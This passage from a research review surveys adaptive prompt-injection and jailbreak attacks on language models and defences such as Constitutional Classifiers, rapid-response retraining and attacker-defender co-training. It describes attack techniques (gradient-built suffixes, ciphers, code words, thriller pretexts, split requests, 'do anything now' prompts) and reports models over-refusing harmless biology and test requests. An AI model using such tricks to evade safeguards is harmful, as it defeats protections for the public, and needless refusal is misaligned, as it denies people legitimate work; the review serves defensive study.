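*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern seven months before Nasr and colleagues. The researchers tested eight defences on 100 prompt injection cases, using agents built on two small language models. One defence was a simple form of adversarial training. The researchers ran recorded attacks on the agent, kept the ones that failed, and trained the agent further on those attacks and its own correct responses. Although this training used only attacks the agent could already resist, attack success on the weaker agent fell from 56 to 12 per cent.

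The researchers then used the models' gradients to compute extra text for each injection, tailored to the defence being tested. Attack success rose above 50 per cent for every defence on both agents. On the stronger agent, the original attacks had succeeded only 9 per cent of the time, even with no defence. A filter that had flagged 61 per cent of the original attacks on the weaker agent flagged 1 per cent of the new ones.

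This is strong evidence that recorded attacks made the defences look better than they were, but weaker evidence about attacks on commercial systems, because outsiders can't compute gradients on a model whose parameters are secret. Zhan and colleagues also compare adapted attacks on defended agents with unadapted attacks on undefended ones, so it is hard to tell how much the defences slowed the attacker down. The query counts for Meta SecAlign do show this.

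### Fifteen attempts instead of one

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, come closest to separating adaptation from repetition. They wrote 21 scenarios in which an agent does a job and an attacker controls part of what the agent reads. In one, the agent assesses a company's suppliers, and the attacker plays a supplier that tries to get a higher score than it deserves. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could see how each earlier one had gone. The defender had no memory of earlier attempts.

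On the first attempt, the attackers succeeded in none of the contests against Opus or GPT-5.4 and in 1 per cent of those against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9 per cent against Opus, 9.5 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 per cent against Gemini. The rates were still rising when the attempts ran out.

Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios to find out whether the extra attempts or the feedback made the difference. All the attackers had 15 attempts, but half of them could not see their earlier attempts or the defender's replies. Attackers who could see this history won 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had repaired, but 11 against none is still a large difference. At least in these scenarios, learning from failure mattered far more than trying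 again. The comparison may somewhat overstate the value of feedback, since a language model that can't see its earlier attempts is likely to write much the same thing each time. An attacker without feedback who deliberately tried 15 different ideas might have won a few contests.

Jain and colleagues also recorded the successful adaptive attacks and replayed them. The recorded attacks worked 67 per cent of the time against the model they had beaten, and 12 per cent of the time against the other two models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Doing well on attacks recorded against another model may therefore be weak evidence that a model can resist attacks, particularly if the other model was easier to fool.

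The attackers' success rates are much lower than the 96 per cent for Meta SecAlign, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say that the newer models are safer. The newer models faced only 15 attempts rather than 800, the tasks were different, and the attacking models sometimes refused to attack. The scoring was also rather strict. Under a broader check for forbidden output, the number of successful attacks rises from 108 to 152, and Opus does worse than GPT-5.4 instead of slightly better.

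Averages also hide weaknesses in particular tasks. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, attackers got Opus to reveal a previous user's secret in 38 contests and Gemini in 12. When the attackers forged a change to a reviewer's score, Gemini accepted the paper in 47 contests and Opus in none.

In another small experiment, attack success fell from 57 to 31 per cent when the defender could see the earlier rounds of the same conversation. An attacker who can open a new conversation for each attempt takes that advantage away.

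### How many attempts should the attacker get?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has, as with good encryption. But they don't think a defence meets that standard if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. They therefore judge each defence by the strongest attacker they can find.

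He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* that tests should not treat access to the target as unlimited, because companies limit how fast a customer can send queries and may suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious ones. The researchers therefore compared 11 jailbreak methods by the share of harmful requests on which each succeeded within the same number of queries. On one Llama model, a method that uses feedback to refine its attacks succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests within 5 queries, compared with 43.5 per cent for a method that just keeps making random changes to the wording. Within 100 queries, the random method succeeded on 96.0 per cent and the feedback method on 91.5 per cent.

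This result complicates the lesson from the 15-attempt experiment. Feedback can be decisive when attempts are few or the right idea is hard to find by chance, but against some models an attacker can succeed without it by trying often enough. The result also means that researchers can make their attack look better than a rival's by choosing the number of attempts at which to stop the comparison. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) also gives the same number of queries to the attacks it compares within each category.

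Others would measure the attacker's effort differently. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the arithmetic operations an attack requires, so that attacks using gradients can be compared with attacks using a second language model. He and colleagues reply that outsiders can't count the operations inside a closed model, and that two attacks requiring the same amount of computation may carry very different risks of detection. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on a large share of the requests in a field such as chemistry. By this measure, a model with ten separate weaknesses is cheaper to break than a model with one weakness that appears in ten forms.

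Some comparisons would still be unfair under a shared budget. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets and inconsistent methods can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Rando and colleagues add that researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that the judge can be wrong or the attack can manipulate it too. Nasr and colleagues had a version of this problem when their attacker on StruQ learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

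A developer choosing between two defences would benefit from knowing how many queries an attack takes, so the results of Nasr and colleagues would be more useful with success rates at 10, 50 and 100 queries. But Meta SecAlign would still do badly under a fair query limit. Half of the successful searches needed no more than 37 queries, and most searches gained little after the first 100 to 200. Suspending accounts wouldn't stop attackers either, because the model's parameters are public and attackers can practise on their own copies. Chen and colleagues don't dispute the result. They cite it in a later revision of their paper and write that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks".

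Budgets matter more for the filters, which Nasr and colleagues concede can still be worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attackers, who may be the majority. Their figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that even this protection can make an agent much less useful. With no filter, the recorded attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time and the agent completed 74 per cent of its ordinary tasks. The PIGuard filter stopped the recorded attack completely but cut task completion to 39 per cent. PromptGuard, another filter, left the agent almost as useful as before, but the recorded attack still succeeded 26 per cent of the time.

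## When training on prepared attacks carries over to new ones

The best evidence that rehearsed defence can carry over to new attacks comes from filters that Anthropic trained on prepared examples to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These filters held out for thousands of hours against people who could adapt. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues got most of their attacks past every filter they tested.

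### From written rules to training examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with written rules they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, one list forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals. Another list covers permitted topics, such as household cleaning products, common medicines and school chemistry.

A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for every category on both lists. The researchers had models translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it to invent new ones. The researchers prepared all these attacks before anyone attacked the finished filters, but the attacks covered a great many types.

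The researchers used the examples to train two filters. The input filter reads the user's request. The output filter reads the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and cuts the answer off if it looks harmful. For an answer of T tokens, training the output filter reduces

λ · N + Σₜ L(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the filter's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that y is 1. L is large when the estimate is far from y, and Σₜ adds it up over all T positions. N is the usual next-token prediction loss, which stabilizes the training, and λ sets its weight. Because every position is compared with the label for the whole answer, the filter learns to flag harmful answers early. The filter can't undo a cutoff, so the training gradually replaces the current estimate with the highest one so far.

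An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but a useful answer still has to contain the forbidden information. This may be why the output filter did better on types of attack left out of training than on familiar ones. The unfamiliar disguises were in the requests, which the output filter doesn't read. Sharma and colleagues also suspect that the unfamiliar attacks led the model to write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

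### Two months of attacks and a public challenge

For the first live test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it over two months (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports contained one, even when answers needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required full detail, the best report got five answers, and the best attacker got six across all of their reports.

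This was a much harder test than replaying recorded jailbreaks, because the attackers could see what the filters blocked and try something else. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a usable product.

Sharma and colleagues then trained cheaper filters that refused far less often. On generated attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques left out of the training, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86 per cent without the filters to 4.4 per cent with them. The filters refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The 4.4 per cent may be slightly too low, because the researchers had set the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak collection, within limits on false alarms.

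In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack filters guarding against eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, and 339 people got past the first question. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful attackers used ciphers and role-play, and replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

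Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but it could update a real product after the first successful attack.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the earlier test because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The filters failed often when each question is counted separately. In the two-month test, more than 30 reports got at least a half-detailed answer to the easiest question, and four got one to the hardest. This is closer to how Nasr and colleagues counted, so the two sets of results differ less than they seem to.

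Sharma and colleagues care about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs good help with nearly all of them. They illustrate this with a simple model in which someone completes a step 95 per cent of the time with full instructions and 50 per cent with half the detail. If the filters allow full instructions for 60 per cent of steps and half the detail for the rest, the chance of completing each step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over ten steps, the chance of success is 0.77¹⁰, about 7 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for someone with full instructions throughout. But the model allows only one try at each step, and a real attacker who gets a poor answer can ask again.

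The argument over what counts as a jailbreak returned in June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

### The 2026 filters

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the original design. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and had the model put them together. Others got the model to answer in code words, which the output filter couldn't interpret because it never saw the request. Such tricks can also make the model less useful. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 per cent, one to 32 per cent and the other to 49 per cent.

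Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used one filter that checks the answer together with the request. Their existing input filter did this well without special training. To reduce computation, they added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full filter. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes.

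| Design | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check, then full filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then full filter and probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious flaw here means a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the usual detail. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and none got answers that detailed to all eight. Anthropic estimates that this version adds roughly 1 per cent to running costs.

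The final version uses much less computation, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. If it were no better than the original design, a gap at least this large in the number of flaws would still occur by chance about one time in seven. The company also describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent improvement, but the original design, as rebuilt for this comparison, had a rate of only 0.073 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version that combines a lightweight check with a full filter.

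### Turning one attack into a thousand

Developers can also wait for a new attack and prepare for others like it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six jailbreak strategies. They took one successful example of each and had a language model summarise how it worked, then write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained an input filter on the imitations and harmless requests.

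The retrained filter cut the average success rate of new attacks by 99.6 per cent when they used the strategies it had trained on, and by 93.6 per cent when they used altered versions. For example, one altered attack used Morse code, while the filter had trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, or in numerical character codes. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly after retraining.

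The imitations accounted for much of the gain because they added variety, not just more training. When the researchers used no imitations and repeated the one observed example until the training set was equally large, attacks on the retrained filter succeeded about 12 per cent of the time. With 1,000 imitations, attacks succeeded about 1.3 per cent of the time.

The researchers chose the altered attacks, and no attacker revised them after seeing the new filter. In the terms used for judo partners, the attacker was varying, not adaptive. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might design attacks to evade it. The method also comes too late if a single harmful answer can cause a disaster.

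Anthropic has since used a similar approach on a released model, though it has not said whether it generated imitations. In May 2025, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and other public sites. The following summer, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how, within about two weeks, the company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of the technique, which would better test whether the training carried over.

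### Rewordings, new families and attackers who adapt

Training on prepared attacks usually carries over to rewordings. *Rapid Response* is good evidence of this because its same-strategy tests used harmful requests that were not in the training examples. *Snare* (2026) tests a defence against jailbreaks that add a computer-generated string of text to a request. The defence still worked on requests reworded by another model and on harmful requests outside its training data. It also gave some protection against jailbreaks without such strings.

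Results on unseen families of attack are also surprisingly good. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a filter that catches attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The researchers trained the filter on three of four families of attack, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each family had been left out once. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98 per cent of the attacks from the unseen family, with no false alarms on about 1,000 harmless prompts in each test. But a score so close to perfect suggests that the families have a lot in common, since all four are ways of extracting hidden instructions.

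A broader test comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which adjusts the strength of selected components inside a language model so that it refuses harmful requests. The researchers changed which harmful examples it trained on and measured the average share of test attacks it rejected:

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected |
|---|---|
| Plain requests, no jailbreaks | 96.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 98.3% |
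| Jailbreaks found by computer search | 97.2% |
| All three | 96.6% |

Training on all three types worked no better than training on any one of them, and the version trained without jailbreaks did almost exactly as well. An average can hide weak resistance to one family of attacks, and every version had an over-refusal rate above 10 per cent. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model must rehearse each kind of attack to resist it.

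Cunningham and colleagues held out attackers rather than attacks. They tested their probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people whose attempts were not in the training data, and about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded. This split fits the real problem well, since a developer can't know in advance who will attack. But these people had not been attacking the probe, so none of them had adapted to it.

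The evidence is much less reassuring when attackers revise their attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, tested four families of automated jailbreak with 7,826 harmful requests. The two models stopped nearly all the attacks that used a fixed disguise, and most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive. Nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly what the models trained on, so the study can't show how much of this protection came from training on prepared attacks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that an automated attacker succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers in February 2026, and Anthropic confirmed this.

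Training that carries over to a new family of attacks may still fail against someone who adapts, because they need only one attack that gets through, even from a family the filter usually stops. Prepared training can make such an attack much harder to find. Participants in the public challenge needed more than five days to find a universal jailbreak, while searches against Meta SecAlign often found a successful injection within a few dozen queries. The comparison is loose, because a universal jailbreak is a much harder goal than a single injection.

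### What seems to make the difference

The most obvious explanation for the successes is that the training examples were varied. Sharma and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and found that their filters generally became more robust as they transformed the examples in more ways. Earlier, they had trained a model directly on successful attacks, and the training did not reliably carry over even from ordinary text to code. A prepared set can also be more varied than the attacks a learning opponent produces, if that opponent settles on a few tricks.

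But *AttentionSwitch* did well on unseen jailbreaks after training on plain requests alone, so a model doesn't always need a broad set of attacks. KataGo's repeated losses to new rings show that breadth may not be enough either. The examples probably need to vary in ways that separate the real danger from its usual appearance. A few rings that differ in these ways may work better than a thousand of similar shape.

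Training should also carry over better when the forbidden subject is narrow, because the developer can cover most of it with examples. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks for biological misuse took testers at the AI Security Institute five hours, while those for other harmful material took ten minutes. The testers still broke every system they tested. The gap is consistent with narrow subjects being easier to defend, but companies also work harder on biological weapons than on most other harms, and Davies attributes safety improvements to this kind of investment.

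KataGo's ring problem was about as narrow as a subject can be, so narrowness doesn't guarantee success either. A subject can also be narrow without a clear boundary. Vaccine researchers may need to grow a dangerous virus, and a hospital's request to do so may look much like a terrorist's. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

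Written rules made this easier to correct. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, generated new examples from them and retrained the filter. Biology requests then went to a weaker model about 85 per cent less often. A collection of recorded attacks would have helped little, because it contains no examples of what a doctor or student should be allowed to ask.

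The best explanation may be that training carries over when it teaches a general rule rather than a surface pattern. Peng and colleagues compared their retrained filter with a list of text patterns that a language model had written to match the observed attacks. With one example per strategy, both methods cut the success rate of new attacks by a factor of more than fifteen when those attacks used the same strategies. When the strategies were altered, the text patterns lost much more of their effect than the retrained filter did. Harmless examples can also discourage a filter from relying on surface patterns. If the training data includes harmless questions about bleach and batteries, a filter that blocks every mention of chemicals will get many of them wrong.

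But writing down a rule doesn't ensure that the model learns it. The early version of SecAlign, for example, learned to ignore whichever instruction came last rather than the injected one. Even a filter that has learned the right rule may lack the information to apply it. When an attacker replaced a chemical's name with a harmless word, the output filter could not recognise the danger from the answer alone. More examples might have helped a little, but letting the filter read the request as well was more direct.

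### Keeping old attacks as regression tests

Programmers use regression tests to check that a change to a program hasn't brought back an old bug. When they fix a bug, they save the input that caused it and run it again after every later change. A developer can do the same with recorded attacks on a model. Finding them takes no further computing, and running the same attacks on two versions of the model allows an exact comparison.

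Sharma and colleagues recommend such tests because a new version can look better overall while becoming more vulnerable to one type of jailbreak. Suppose a collection has 900 role-play attacks and 100 ciphers. The old filter blocks 864 of the role-play attacks and 96 of the ciphers, or 96 per cent of each. The new one blocks 891 role-play attacks but only 80 ciphers. The overall score rises from 96.0 to 97.1 per cent, but five times as many ciphers get through. The developer will notice the weakness only by scoring each type separately.

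The tests also need harmless requests, because a filter could pass every attack test by refusing everything. Sharma and colleagues advise including real traffic for this reason. When a developer loosens a filter, it also matters whether the filter still catches harmful requests. Anthropic checked this after rewriting its biology rules to allow more questions, and verified that the retrained filter still generally caught harmful requests and those with both peaceful and military uses.

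KataGo's May 2024 network would easily have passed a regression test on the previous cyclic attack, even though it usually lost to the larger ring. The developer could reasonably say that the old attack no longer worked, and could add the larger ring to the collection for next time.

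## Training a language model against an attacker that learns

A saved collection of attacks grows only when somebody finds a new one. In co-training, a second language model searches for new attacks and can keep doing so as the defender improves. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, AdvGRPO, in *Learning to Attack and Defend*.

### One cycle of AdvGRPO

The cycle starts with a harmful goal, such as a plan for identity theft, from a standard list. The attacker model receives the goal with instructions for disguising it, and writes a request. The request might ask for help with a thriller whose hero has to understand every step of the crime. The defender model sees only this request and answers it.

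A third model, GPT-4.1, acts as judge. It marks the answer from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), then combines the marks into a score between 0 and 1:

A = a(c + d) / 200

An answer with marks of 9, 7 and 5 scores 9 × 12 / 200 = 0.54, while a refusal scores close to zero. The judge also gives the attacker's request a score, P, for being coherent, following the instructions and sticking to the original goal. Without P, the attacker could drift towards easier requests that have little to do with the goal.

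The two models take turns learning: the attacker trains for ten steps to raise A and P while the defender is frozen, then the defender trains for ten steps to lower A while the attacker is frozen. The defender could lower A as far as possible by refusing every request, so half of the requests it trains on are harmless. The judge gives its responses to these a score, H, for relevance and detail, and a refusal scores almost nothing.

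With φ for the attacker's parameters and θ for the defender's, the objectives are roughly

maximise over φ: E[A + ½P] on harmful goals

maximise over θ: E[1 − A] on harmful goals + E[H] on harmless requests

where E is an average over the training examples. The two sides pull A in opposite directions, as in the min-max objective for image classifiers, but this attacker is a model that carries what it has learned from one request to the next.

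The objectives are only rough because AdvGRPO rescales the scores before using them. The attacker makes eight attempts at each goal, and AdvGRPO compares each attempt with the others. Suppose the defender gives two harmful answers, each with A = 0.8, and refuses six times. Its rewards, 1 − A, are 0.2 twice and 1 six times, so their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.35. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.73 for each harmful answer and +0.58 for each refusal. Training then makes the harmful answers less likely and the refusals more likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

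### Results on recorded attacks

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, against attackers of two sizes. They then tested it on four published collections of jailbreaks. One of these, DAN, contains prompts that people had shared online, including many that tell the model to play a character who can "do anything now". The first four rows below show the percentage of prompts that got harmful content:

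| Test set | Original model | After training with 7B attacker | After training with 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| DAN | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 99.2 | 95.6 | 88.8 |

Training with the 14B attacker produced the safest model, but also the one that refused most often. It refused about 11 in 100 harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, compared with about 1 in 100 for the original model. Some of its extra safety may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. It did better on XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, answering 93.6 per cent compared with the original's 95.6 per cent. Its scores for knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

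All four jailbreak collections are fixed attack sets. The defender had not practised on them, so the results are good evidence that the benefits of co-training carry over to unfamiliar recorded attacks. The results don't show how the defender would do against a new attacker trained to beat it. In the nine rounds of Go, defenders that beat their training opponent in more than 95 per cent of games still lost to later opponents.

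Two earlier methods also trained Qwen2.5-7B. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, presented AdvGame, which trains a separate attacker and defender at the same time. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, presented Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare AdvGRPO with these methods using figures from Paulus and colleagues. But even the original model scored differently in the two studies, so the changes within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows:

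| Method and tester | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 |
| AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 |
| Self-RedTeam (Paulus and colleagues) | 31.6 → 16.8 | 69.6 → 41.1 | 36.3 → 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) | 27.8 → 16.1 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 |

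AdvGame cut attack success the most on all three sets, relative to where each model started. On DAN, Liu and colleagues found a large benefit from Self-RedTeam while Paulus and colleagues found none, perhaps because the two teams used different judges.

The mismatch also undermines one of AdvGRPO's apparent advantages. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders answer more of the harmless XSTest requests than AdvGame's defender, which answered 81.2 per cent. But in the tests by Paulus and colleagues, the original model answered only 82.4 per cent, so AdvGame lowered that rate by about one percentage point.

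AdvGame worked less well on a Llama model. DAN attacks still succeeded 42.0 per cent of the time, down from 49.3, and the model answered only 69.9 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.8.

### How much the attacker's learning adds

Liu and colleagues came closest to directly comparing training on fixed attacks with training against an attacker that learns. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-14B on a fixed attack set and another by self-play. On WildJailbreak, attack success fell from 74.2 per cent to 51.4 per cent with the fixed set and to 27.2 per cent with self-play. On DAN, it fell from 21.7 per cent to 12.2 per cent with the fixed set and to 4.0 per cent with self-play.

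However, both copies became much worse at ordinary conversation. To prevent this, the researchers mixed in examples of the original model's own answers. Self-play's lead then shrank on WildJailbreak, where the rates were 37.2 per cent for self-play and 50.5 per cent for the other copy, and disappeared on DAN, where they were 10.6 and 10.4 per cent. Self-play still looks better overall.

Paulus and colleagues tried a version of AdvGame in which the attacker kept writing new requests but never got better at jailbreaking, so its attacks varied but did not adapt. The defender trained against it had attack success rates of 5.1 per cent on HarmBench, 16.6 on WildJailbreak and 15.0 on DAN. With a learning attacker, the rates were 4.7, 8.5 and 10.3 per cent. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore came from practice against new requests, and the attacker's learning added a smaller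 amount.

Other design choices mattered more. AdvGame's judge normally compares two answers and picks the better one. When it scored each answer separately, attack success on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8 per cent. Paulus and colleagues suspect that mistakes in separate scores are easier for models to exploit.

AdvGame also changes the attacker's reward. It rewards the attacker for getting the defender to mistake one kind of request for the other, by helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. If the attacker won whenever the defender answered badly, it could win by provoking gibberish.

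### Fresh attacks on the co-trained models

Paulus and colleagues also attacked their finished models with three established methods that adapt to the target. In PAIR, a language model rewrites a request after seeing the target's replies. TAP does the same but explores several branches of rewordings and drops the weak ones. GCG uses the target's gradient to choose text, often unreadable, to add to the request.

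| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

These results are better evidence of robustness than any score on recorded jailbreaks. AdvGame's defender was trained only against readable requests, and it resisted PAIR and TAP much better than it resisted GCG. But the researchers ran all three attacks with default settings, so an attacker who tuned the search to AdvGame, or trained a new model against it, would probably do better.

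Liu and colleagues found smaller gains against adaptive attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam cut PAIR's success rate from 30.5 to 18.5 per cent, but the success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over a whole conversation, fell only from 88 to 80 per cent. Self-RedTeam had trained the model only on single requests, so the model had no training against attacks that build up gradually. The AdvGRPO defenders also lacked this training, although Bullwinkel and colleagues did train attackers for conversations of several turns, and these were their strongest attackers.

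Co-training did better than training on fixed attacks when the models were tested on recorded jailbreaks. But the main adaptive tests of AdvGame and Self-RedTeam leave out the models that trained without a learning attacker, so we can't tell from them whether co-training also does better against people or programs that adapt.

### Why a weak attacker teaches little

AdvGRPO provides no training signal when the attacker can't fool the defender. If the defender refuses all eight attempts at a goal, every reward is 1, so no answer is better or worse than the average and the method doesn't change the model. Refusing clumsy attacks is also easier than inventing good ones, so a defender that starts out evenly matched with its attacker soon gets ahead.

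Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone before co-training began. Without this step, attacks on the finished defender succeeded an average of 32.1 per cent of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 21.8 per cent for the full method. On DAN, the averages were 29.4 and 22.9 per cent. Each average comes from only three runs, and the WildJailbreak results without the step varied so much that the difference there could easily be chance. Even without the step, the defender did far better than the original model, presumably because its attacker gained some skill during co-training.

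Removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a strong attacker. One uncensored Llama model attacked GPT-4.1 with single messages and succeeded on only 14.1 per cent of a standard set of goals. The trained 14B attacker succeeded on 79.1 per cent, up from 23.3 per cent before training.

AdvGame seems to contradict all this, since its defender learned a great deal against an unskilled attacker. The judging may explain why. When the defender deflects the same harmful request twice, the judge still picks the better answer, so the defender can learn even from an attack that fails.

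### Attackers that keep telling the same story

A strong attacker can still be a poor training partner if it relies on one kind of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues sampled eight attacks per goal from a trained attacker, and nearly all were requests for help with a thriller or crime novel. This happens because once the thriller framing beats the alternatives, training makes it more common, and the attacker tries other framings too rarely to find another that works.

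The researchers tried rewarding the attacker for less predictable wording at the start of each attack. The attacker added documentaries, training courses and security consultancies to its pretexts, but it still presented the harmful request as part of a respectable job or a piece of fiction. Its success rate fell from 83.9 to 73.4 per cent. With a larger reward, it began to write incoherent text.

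Bullwinkel and colleagues think narrow practice may explain why their defender did worse on DAN. This is plausible, but they measured the narrowing in attackers that had trained against an unchanging GPT-4.1. A defender that also learned might have made them vary their attacks more. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker facing a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent.

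A novelty reward gives the attacker extra reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) compared this with other ways of producing varied training data for four small language models in *Active Attacks*. They trained each model to refuse the attacks one method had found, then tested it against attacks from a range of methods. Models trained on attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning resisted 81.5 per cent on average, and those trained with a novelty reward resisted 82.9 per cent. A third method, GFlowNet, teaches the attacker to produce many different successful attacks instead of concentrating on the best. Models trained on its attacks resisted 91.0 per cent.

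In Active Attacks, the researchers train the attacker for a while and teach the target to refuse the attacks found so far. They then reset the attacker to its original state and start again. The easy attacks no longer work, so the attacker has to find harder ones, and the reset keeps it from falling back on what it learned earlier. In Go, by contrast, each of the nine attackers continued from the one before. At the end, the researchers train the final defender on the attacks from all the rounds together, so that it doesn't learn to refuse only the latest ones.

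Combined with GFlowNet, this method raised average resistance to 99.7 per cent and used about 6 per cent more computing. Its attacks succeeded 31.28 per cent of the time against a model trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while ordinary GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07 per cent of the time against a model trained on its attacks. The method looks promising but needs testing on elaborate jailbreaks, because many of these attacks were plain questions, such as how to find someone's home address.

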